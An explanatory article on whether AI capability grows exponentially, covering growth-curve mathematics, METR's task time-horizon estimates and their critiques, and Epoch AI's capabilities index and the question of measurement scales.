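# Whether AI progress is exponential, and how immature systems can improve quickly

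## What exponential growth means and what is said to be growing

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by a constant percentage per unit of time, so that it doubles at regular intervals. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have applied the term to their field since the 1960s. Since 2025, the claim that AI progress is exponential has rested mainly on charts of what AI models can do, some of which show doublings every few months. Critics reply that the curves will flatten, that the charts measure something other than capability, or that present systems are too unreliable for the trend to matter.

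A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same percentage in each period of time. People often use "exponential" to mean "very fast", but exponential growth can be slow. Savings at 2% annual interest grow exponentially and take 35 years to double. The claim that AI progress is exponential is therefore a claim that some particular quantity grows this way, and people who make it often have different quantities in mind.

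### Growth curves

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount in every period, and exponentially when it gains the same percentage. Growth is faster than exponential when the percentage itself rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. An S-curve (also called a sigmoid or logistic curve) is nearly exponential at first, slows after an inflection point and levels off at a ceiling. The table shows each kind of growth over five periods from a starting value of 2.

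| Growth | Formula for A(t) | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | A₀ + bt | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Exponential | A₀ · 2^(t/T) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Faster than exponential: double exponential | A₀^(c^t) | 2 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 10.4 | 33.4 | 193 |
| Faster than exponential: hyperbolic | A₀ / (1 − t/S) | 2 | 2.4 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| S-shaped (logistic) | K / (1 + (K/A₀ − 1) · 2^(−t/T)) | 2 | 3.6 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 14.4 |

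A₀ is the starting value and t is the number of periods elapsed. The linear series adds b = 2 each period. The doubling time T is one period, and c is 1.5. The hyperbola goes to infinity at S = 6. The S-curve has its ceiling at K = 18 and its inflection point halfway up, in period 3.

The hyperbolic series has the lowest values in the table for four periods and catches up with the linear series only in period 5, but in period 6 its formula gives infinity. The value takes 3 periods to double from 2 to 4, then 1.5 to reach 8 and 0.75 to reach 16. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 6 periods.

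Most of these curves come from the equation dA/dt = kAʳ, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) takes as the usual starting point for modelling AI that improves AI. Here dA/dt is the speed at which A grows, and r sets how strongly that speed depends on A's current size. Growth is linear when r = 0, exponential when r = 1, and hyperbolic when r is above 1 (the table uses r = 2). Ord shows that a narrow class of curves lies between exponential and hyperbolic growth. For example, dA/dt = A log A gives a double exponential, which eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential but stays finite at every date.

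The equation for an S-curve subtracts a term that slows growth: dA/dt = kA − kA²/K. While A is small compared with K, this term has little effect and the curve is almost exactly exponential. As A approaches K, the two terms nearly cancel and growth slows toward zero.

Mathematicians call the point where a hyperbola reaches infinity a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach it; the formula is useful, if at all, only over some range before that point. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which discusses the path from human-level to superhuman AI, likewise predicts that limits will lower growth rates long before the singularity, making the curve S-shaped.

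Some quantities have a maximum by definition, so they cannot keep growing exponentially. The research group Epoch AI reports in its *Data Insights* that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, roughly a sixfold increase. The share cannot rise sixfold again, because that would take it to 150%. Test scores with a maximum of 100% are limited in the same way, so a score that levels off may reflect the test's ceiling rather than a slowdown in the models' improvement.

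### Doubling times and logarithmic axes

A quantity that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) in a year. That factor is about 3.3 for a doubling time of 7 months, 8 for 4 months, and about 10 for 3.6 months. Small differences in doubling time lead to large differences in total growth within a few years. Over three years, a quantity that doubles every 7 months grows about 35-fold, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows 1,024-fold.

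Charts of exponential growth usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples. The step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 50 to 100. An exponential climbs one doubling step per doubling time, so it appears as a straight line. If T is the doubling time, then log₂A = log₂A₀ + t/T, which is a line with slope 1/T. On this axis, linear growth bends towards the horizontal, an S-curve levels off, and anything faster than exponential bends upward.

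In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and found an upward bend of this kind. The doubling time fell from three years in 1910–1950 to two years in 1950–1966 and to one year by 2001. Kurzweil concluded that the rate of exponential growth was itself growing exponentially.

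The same essay uses the internet's growth to illustrate the difference between level (how far something has come) and rate (how fast it is growing). During the 1980s the internet went from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years, and few people outside the field noticed. A decade later it went from 20 million to 80 million, also in two years. The rate was the same, a doubling every year, but the level was a thousand times higher. For AI, level means how capable systems are at a given date, and rate means how fast they are improving.

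### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Its development begins with pretraining, in which developers feed billions or trillions of examples of text, images or other data through a neural network, a large web of adjustable connections. An algorithm changes the strength of those connections whenever the network makes mistakes. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a recent model, Claude Fable 5.1, lists its training data as public internet data, other public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models.

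Much of the further training that follows is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the developer's software adjusts it according to how well it scores. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a computer can check the answers. Developers have used it to produce reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer and so use more computing power per question. OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024. An agent is a model connected to tools such as a web browser, a memory or a computer's controls, so it can carry out a task over many steps with little supervision.

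According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computing power when models run. Before that, most came from larger models and larger pretraining runs. A chart of training runs alone therefore leaves out part of what now improves models.

### Four meanings of AI progress

People use "AI progress" to mean the inputs to development, test scores, the ability to do real work, or effects on the economy. Each partly depends on the one before it, but they need not grow along the same curve.

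The case for exponential growth is clearest for inputs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year. Chips improve more slowly, with performance per dollar rising 49% a year. Not all of the rates are steady. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so its growth is exponential within each period but slower in the second.

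Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since the first reasoning models, the top score has risen linearly by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Scores can rise linearly while computing power grows exponentially, if computing power doubles at regular intervals and each doubling adds the same number of points. *From AGI to ASI* makes the general point that exponential growth in computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, may produce linear growth in capability, exponential growth, or something in between.

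Another way of scoring tests shows exponential growth. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. On METR's software tasks, this length has doubled every few months, but the rate depends heavily on test conditions. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers models from 2019 to 2026 that had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Under that restriction, the horizon doubled only about once a year and had reached roughly three minutes.

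Doing well on tests is also different from doing a job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its tasks as "cleaner" than most paid work, which involves other people, unwritten context and results that no program can score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems perform impressively in controlled tests but more poorly in real conditions. Even where test results carry over, equal growth on a chart may differ greatly in practical value. Two doublings of the time horizon from 15 seconds to one minute make almost no difference to an employer, while two doublings from two hours to eight extend it to tasks as long as a working day.

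Economic effects also depend on who adopts the systems and what they do with them. Using evidence from before December 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no effect on overall employment and some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in a few exposed occupations, such as writing. By then, computing power for training had been growing fivefold a year for five years. Use can also grow faster than capability. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month, far faster than any of the test results above.

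### History of the claim

The British mathematician I. J. Good made an early claim of exponential growth in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He expected work on AI to "expand exponentially" for about eight years, because programmers could now change their programs in minutes instead of weeks. He was describing growth in the field's activity, and he found it hard to tell where it would level off. He also expected an "explosive" development of science, meaning one far faster than any before it, once a machine could help to design its successor. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

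Good developed the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The argument describes a feedback loop but gives no growth rate. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge later tied the argument to computer hardware, which had improved along a steady curve for decades. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

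Good's dates passed without such a machine, but the hardware trend that Vinge relied on continued. Kurzweil made it the centre of a general theory, the law of accelerating returns, in which each generation of technology supplies the tools for building the next, so progress speeds up. He expected each method of computing to be replaced by another eventually, as transistors had replaced vacuum tubes, and predicted that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would end by 2019 at the latest. His evidence concerned the price of computation, which is an input to AI, and he had to assume that cheaper computation would lead to intelligence.

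The charts of 2025 and 2026 track the performance of AI models directly. METR's time-horizon chart, published in March 2025, showed time horizons doubling about every seven months. In April 2026, The Indian Express reported in a profile of METR that investors and AI companies pored over the chart, and that the doubling time had shortened to three or four months. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from 3.3-fold. It also predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on computing power and could no longer expand so quickly from a small base.

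### The points in dispute

People who accept the same data disagree about which quantity to use to measure progress. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) fits a doubling time of about seven months to results from 2019 to 2025 and infers that AI systems become over three times as capable each year. At that rate, systems in 2030 would be about 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion requires a scale on which "5,000 times as capable" has a definite meaning, and the ECI rises in a straight line across much the same generation of models.

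Researchers also disagree about the shape of the curve and how long growth will last. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) attributes recent progress to two waves, one from scaling up base models and one from training them to reason, each of which follows an S-curve. On that account, growth will level off unless new breakthroughs arrive. Kurzweil also thought that every method reaches its limits, so the two views differ mainly over how reliably a new method arrives in time to replace the old one. AI's contribution to AI research could also make growth faster than exponential. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves the question open, with scenarios for 2030 that range from stagnation to acceleration.

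Finally, the two sides disagree about what present failures prove. Current models still invent facts and write faulty code, and simple errors can derail an agent halfway through a long project. These failures show how capable AI systems are now. They are evidence against a claim about how fast the systems are improving only if they persist from one generation of models to the next, or if they block the uses that would pay for further growth.

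## How task length is measured and why it appears to double

The strongest evidence that AI capability grows exponentially comes from METR's time horizon estimates. Unlike a test score, task length has no maximum, so it can keep doubling as long as models improve and testers can find longer tasks. The estimates range from two seconds for a 2019 model to about 12 hours for a February 2026 model.

### From timed tasks to a trend line

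METR starts by timing how long people take to complete tasks. The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), uses 170 tasks, most of them in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest 66 take a person 1 to 30 seconds. One of these is to identify which of four files is a shell script. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. Seven research-engineering tasks take eight hours each, and the longest tasks take up to 30 hours.

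The human testers were professionals with about five years of experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which limits the influence of one very slow person. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that nobody had timed.

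Each model then attempts each of the same tasks about eight times as an agent, and software marks every attempt as a success or a failure. Tasks that take people longer are harder for models too. In the original study, the logarithm of human time accounted for about four-fifths of the variation in average success between tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a plain-language summary, suggests that this is because agents have more trouble stringing together a long series of actions than carrying out any single step. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out exceptions, including some spatial puzzles that people solve quickly but models find hard, and some jobs that models can finish quickly but would take a person extremely long.

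For each model, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of human time:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the task's human time, and METR fits h and β to the results. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success. METR then plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

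Readers have often misunderstood the resulting number. *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR *Notes*, January 2026), by the study's first author, Thomas Kwa, responds to some of the misinterpretations. A two-hour horizon does not mean that a model works for two hours. METR explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems also do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed.

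### A worked example

Suppose that an invented model attempts tasks of five lengths, with 100 attempts at each length.

| Human time | 4 minutes | 16 minutes | 64 minutes | 256 minutes | 1,024 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 94 | 80 | 50 | 20 | 6 |

These results lie on a logistic curve with β = 1, for which the odds of success equal h/t. The model succeeds half the time on 64-minute tasks, so its 50% horizon is 64 minutes. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, which the model reaches on tasks a quarter as long, so its 80% horizon is 16 minutes. In general, the 50% horizon is 4^(1/β) times the 80% horizon. A flatter curve with β = 0.5 and the same 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of only 4 minutes.

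Suppose three models come out ten months apart and have 50% horizons of 4, 32 and 64 minutes. The base-2 logarithms of these horizons are 2, 5 and 6. The best-fitting straight line through the logarithms rises by 0.2 a month, which is one doubling every five months. The second model lies above the line.

If the human testers were slow and every task really takes half as long, all three horizons halve. Each logarithm then falls by 1 and the slope stays the same. An error that affects only the long tasks would change the slope. If it raised the last horizon from 64 to 128 minutes, the logarithms would be 2, 5 and 7, and the estimated doubling time would fall from five months to four. METR's doubling time can therefore be right even if all its horizons are wrong by the same factor, but not if the error grows or shrinks with task length.

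### Published estimates

Kwa and colleagues measured 12 leading models released between 2019 and 2025. The models' horizons doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). The researchers trusted this slope more than any single model's horizon because tasks that take humans the same time differ widely in difficulty for models, and an unusually easy selection would raise all the horizons together. OpenAI's o3, one of the newest models in the study, was significantly above the trend line, which suggested that growth had sped up.

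The transcripts give some idea of what had improved. Kwa and colleagues sorted 31 failed attempts by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In 12 of its failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work, while o1 did this in only two. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, though the tasks it failed were harder.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the collection to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The long-run trend barely changed, but the recent trend became steeper.

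| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

For models from before 2023, the version 1.1 column reuses the old estimates. The brackets give confidence intervals. *METR time horizons now 10x year* finds growth of about tenfold a year in this release, which corresponds to a doubling every 3.6 months, or 110 days. That falls between the last two figures in the right-hand column.

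Part of the change came from the tasks. On the new set, the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while that of the later GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thought the added tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so that the old and new sets measure slightly different trends.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is a further update, published on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds tasks that are estimated to take people far longer than those in the original collection, and tasks that are more open-ended. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, although models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

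The next table gives 50% horizons for selected models. Several come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) by the journalist Timothy Lee, who took them from METR's chart in April.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | | Lee |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | METR |
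| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | | Lee |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | Lee |

The figures from version 1.1 are slightly too high for recent models. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a setting that keeps the fitted curves from taking extreme shapes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. Lee's figure for GPT-5, taken after the correction, is 3 hours.

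In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus put the top of the updated chart at 16 hours.

Despite the wide intervals, the table supports a doubling time well below seven months for recent models. The horizon grew from 40 minutes to 12 hours in the 14 months between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6, which is 4.2 doublings, or one every 3.4 months. If Claude Opus 4.6's true horizon were only 5 hours, the bottom of its interval, the doubling time would still be 4.8 months. This comparison rests on two models and ignores the uncertainty in o1's horizon, but it agrees with the trend METR fitted to all leading models since 2023.

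### What extrapolation implies

Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to a horizon of 167 hours, or one month of full-time work. They chose a month partly because new employees take about that long to begin producing value for their employer. A model with this horizon might therefore be able to learn an unfamiliar project as a new employee does.

A few doublings can cover a large step in human terms. A working week is 40 hours, so going from week-long tasks to month-long tasks takes about two doublings. That would take 14 months at one doubling every seven months, or about nine months at the 131-day doubling time of version 1.1. By comparison, more than 14 doublings separate GPT-2 from Claude Opus 4.6.

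The original study's central estimate for when AI would reach a one-month (167-hour) horizon was mid-2029. Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 brings that date forward. Getting from 12 hours to 167 takes 3.8 doublings, which would last until spring 2028 at the old rate of 207 days per doubling, or until mid-2027 at 131 days. The date depends as much on the starting horizon as on the doubling time. At 131 days per doubling, a true starting horizon of 5 hours would put the date in December 2027, while one of 66 hours would have put it in August 2026.

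These dates assume that the trend continues and apply only to tasks like METR's. Kwa and colleagues thought most of the uncertainty came from possible changes in the trend and from differences between their tasks and real work, which their calculation left out. They expected that training models to act as agents, and eventually automating AI research, would probably speed up the trend, while limits on the growth of computing power could slow it.

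### The 50% and 80% thresholds

Marcus objects to the chart because a worker who failed at half of all assignments would not keep a job for long. He thinks the main weakness of generative AI is unreliability, which a test that requires only 50% success does not address. When the forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that Claude Mythos Preview had "broken" the chart, Marcus answered that METR's existing tasks leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% success and still more at 95%.

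In the original study, the tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability were four to six times shorter than those they could complete with 50% reliability, but their length doubled almost exactly as fast, every 204 days. A factor of four to six is two to two and a half doublings, so at that rate a model reaches a given task length at 80% reliability about 14 to 18 months after another model reaches it at 50%.

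The results from 2025 fit this reply less well. In *tdko's Shortform*, the LessWrong user tdo (2025) relayed METR's figures for o3, which were 92 minutes at 50% success and 20 minutes at 80%. GPT-5 reached 137 minutes and 25 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that Claude Opus 4.5 then reached 289 minutes at 50% but only 27 at 80%. Over about seven months, the 50% horizon tripled while the 80% horizon grew by a third. All these figures come from the original task set, which has few long tasks, so noise may explain some of the gap. The measured success curve is still flatter, with most of the gain on long tasks that the models completed only some of the time.

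A 50% success rate is also an average, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from task to task. In METR's example, GPT-5 attempted tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For the consistent two-thirds, a user who learns which tasks the model can do can worry much less about the average failure rate.

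METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result because a model with a 99% success rate fails so rarely. METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, since those two trends resemble each other, but nobody has measured this yet.

### Too few long tasks

Locating a logistic curve requires both successes and failures. When a model solves most of the tasks at every length, the data provide little information about where its success rate would fall to 50%, so the horizon depends on the assumed shape of the curve. This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a member of METR's staff, counts 19 tasks in the collection estimated to take humans more than eight hours. Claude Opus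 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, describes even the enlarged version 1.1 of METR's task suite as nearly saturated, meaning that few tasks are still hard enough to test the best models. As a result, the choice of statistical method now affects the estimates more. Lee concluded in April that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the preceding months was real or a statistical artefact. That caution applies more to the newest estimates than to the trend since 2023, which also includes models whose abilities are well within the range the tasks can measure.

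Timing people on long tasks is slow and expensive, so METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in version 1.1, and estimated the lengths of the other 26. The worked example showed that errors confined to long tasks change the slope. If METR's estimates for those tasks were twice the true length, making Claude Opus 4.6's horizon 6 hours instead of 12, the doubling time since o1 would be 4.4 months instead of 3.4. Growth would still be faster than in the original study, but by a smaller margin.

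Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models on the 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. They found that difficulty for models hardly rises as human time goes from 2 to 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

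This easy stretch does not explain the recent acceleration, although a stretch of this kind could make progress look faster than it was. The leading models passed through it between GPT-4 and o1, when the horizon was doubling about every six months. The faster growth came afterwards, on tasks where each further doubling was harder to achieve.

### Training for the tasks

AI models might also improve on METR's tasks without improving as much at anything else. *How to game the METR plot* makes this argument about the original collection, which had only 14 tasks of the lengths that largely determined the newest models' scores. Most were exercises in cybersecurity or machine-learning engineering. The topics are public, so a company could generate similar exercises, or buy them from a data supplier, and train its model on them.

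With so few tasks, a single result can noticeably change the estimated horizon. Suppose a model with the success curve from the worked example solves 7 of 14 tasks that each take about an hour. Solving one more would change its odds from 7:7 to 8:6, and if the fit depended only on those tasks, its horizon would grow by a third.

The post argues that METR happens to measure the skills developers work on hardest, so its trend is unlikely to hold for other skills. It does not accuse anyone of training for the chart. Companies have commercial reasons to improve at these skills, and OpenAI has openly pursued them in its Codex coding models. The objection limits what can be inferred from the chart about AI in general, but the gains in programming are still real. Programming and machine-learning engineering are also among the most important skills for predicting how soon AI could take over AI research.

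### Witkin's critique

The writer Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and argues that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers. His first reason is that the tasks are unrealistic. He says they don't involve other people or results that only a person can judge, few require using a limited resource sparingly, and very few have a penalty for mistakes. Witkin took these points from METR's own paper and credits its researchers with being open about them.

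Kwa and colleagues had tested part of this objection. They rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work "messy", such as novelty or an environment that changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on messier tasks, even when the tasks took humans the same amount of time. But over successive models, performance improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves of the collection, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. This supports the estimated growth rate more than the estimated task lengths themselves. It also covers only the messiness found in tasks a computer can score, so it cannot rule out slower progress on the work Witkin has in mind.

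Witkin's second reason is that METR relied on what he calls an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of its peers to time the tasks. The total of 800 attempts makes the sample sound larger than it is, because nearly a third were on tasks of 30 seconds or less. On the longer tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, so each timed task has only three or four successful attempts on average. Most of the testers had attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

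Measured task length depends heavily on who is timed. Kwa and colleagues also tested models on real repairs to METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on these repairs as the code's maintainers did, and the models' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times. METR accordingly describes a two-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. A maintainer might need 7 to 24 minutes. Anyone who reads the chart as a comparison with experienced staff therefore overestimates the models by two to four doublings.

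If the testers were slower than professionals by the same factor at every task length, correcting for this would shorten every measured horizon by that factor but leave the doubling time unchanged. With a doubling every seven months, AI would reach any given horizon 16 to 29 months later than measured. Witkin's objection would count against the growth rate if the testers' slowness varied with task length, and METR has too few timings of long tasks to rule that out. His objection is therefore a strong reason not to read a 12-hour horizon as 12 hours of a professional's work, but a weaker reason to doubt that the horizon has been doubling.

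### Other benchmarks

Kwa and colleagues tested whether the trend depended on METR's tasks by repeating their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real problems from public software projects. The horizon grew exponentially there too, doubling about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The difference probably comes from the human completion times, which for SWE-bench are estimates of how long an engineer familiar with the code would need. These estimates fall furthest below contractors' times on the easiest problems, so they understate the horizons of weaker models, which makes growth look faster and the 70-day doubling time unreliable.

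METR has since found similar exponential trends in fields beyond software, with very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. *BRIDGE* (2026) criticises the comparison across fields because it depends on strong assumptions about each benchmark's tasks, which become less secure as benchmarks grow more varied and open-ended. It proposes to infer a task's difficulty from the results of many models, then convert that into human time using tasks that people have already completed as a reference. This would avoid timing people anew for every benchmark, but it would mean assuming, for every new task, the link between difficulty and human time that METR tests by timing people.

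It is less certain that growth has sped up everywhere than that it is exponential on METR's tasks. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics, two fields well suited to reinforcement learning. It found no similar acceleration on a fourth measure, WeirdML V2, where models work without external tools. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML V2 results from before the first reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration there.

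## Whether capability has a scale that can be called exponential

METR has found that the length of the software tasks AI models can complete has been doubling. To conclude from this that AI capability is growing exponentially, one must also assume that capability is proportional to task length. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which covers many of the same models over the same years, rises in a straight line. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the two charts show the same progress on different vertical axes, and that neither axis measures capability. If so, the claim that capability is growing exponentially is neither true nor false until someone specifies a scale.

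### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, equal differences in the number mean equal differences in the thing measured. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so multiples are meaningful. Celsius is an interval scale. A rise from 20°C to 30°C is half as large as a rise from 100°C to 120°C, and this is also true in Fahrenheit. But 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C, because the zero is only a convention. Kelvin is a ratio scale because it starts at absolute zero, so doubling a temperature in kelvins has a physical meaning.

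Suppose a liquid warms from 1°C to 2°C, 4°C and then 8°C. The Celsius readings double each time, but the Fahrenheit readings (33.8, 35.6, 39.2 and 46.4) do not. The increases between the Fahrenheit readings (1.8, 3.6 and 7.2) still double. An interval scale is therefore enough to tell steady growth from accelerating growth, but "it doubles every year" and "it is ten times better" need a ratio scale. An ordinal scale supports neither kind of claim, because any relabelling that keeps the order is equally valid, and a suitable one can turn any rising curve into any other.

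Lewis argues that the shape of the capability curve reflects the choice of axis. His first premise is that claims about the shape of growth need an interval scale and claims about multiples need a ratio scale. His second is that nobody has shown any AI measure to be either kind of scale for capability. The first premise is mathematical, so the dispute is about the second, which Lewis defends by examining each kind of measure in turn.

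### Raw scores and Elo ratings

A test score is a ratio scale for the number of correct answers. Someone who gets six out of ten has 50% more correct answers than someone who gets four, but that does not make them 50% better at mathematics. The practical value of each extra point also varies. An autopilot that is right 99% of the time is useless, and nearly all its value comes from the last fraction of a percent. But a system that made a scientific breakthrough in 1% of its attempts would be extremely valuable.

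Elo ratings, which come from chess, seem more promising. The formula converts the difference between two players' ratings into a chance of winning:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1, whoever the players are. If we define a player's strength as 10^(R/400), where R is the player's rating, then doubling strength doubles the odds against every opponent, which makes strength a ratio scale. A player whose rating rises linearly by 400 points a year therefore grows exponentially in strength, by a factor of ten each year. One reply to Lewis makes the same point about AI, arguing that the ECI and the time horizon express the same thing in different units.

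Measuring strength by the odds of winning works for chess because being good at chess is nearly the same as winning games. The same method can be applied to a mathematics test by treating each question as an opponent. A student who answers six out of ten questions correctly has odds of 3 to 2, and one who answers four correctly has odds of 2 to 3, so the first student is rated 2.25 times as strong. This ratio correctly compares their odds of answering those questions, but it does not mean that the first student is 2.25 times as good at mathematics.

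The odds of winning a contest also depend on how small a difference between contestants it can detect. In Lewis's example, Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will hire her almost every time, while one who notices only differences of 50% or more will often choose Bob.

### How Epoch AI computes the ECI

Epoch AI builds the ECI with item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. For each model and benchmark, the expected score is

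score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply it separates models. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. To raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, a model must gain about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI.

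Epoch AI estimates every C, D and α together, choosing the values that best fit all the scores. The calculation doesn't use release dates or amounts of computing power, so it doesn't force the ECI to rise in a straight line over time.

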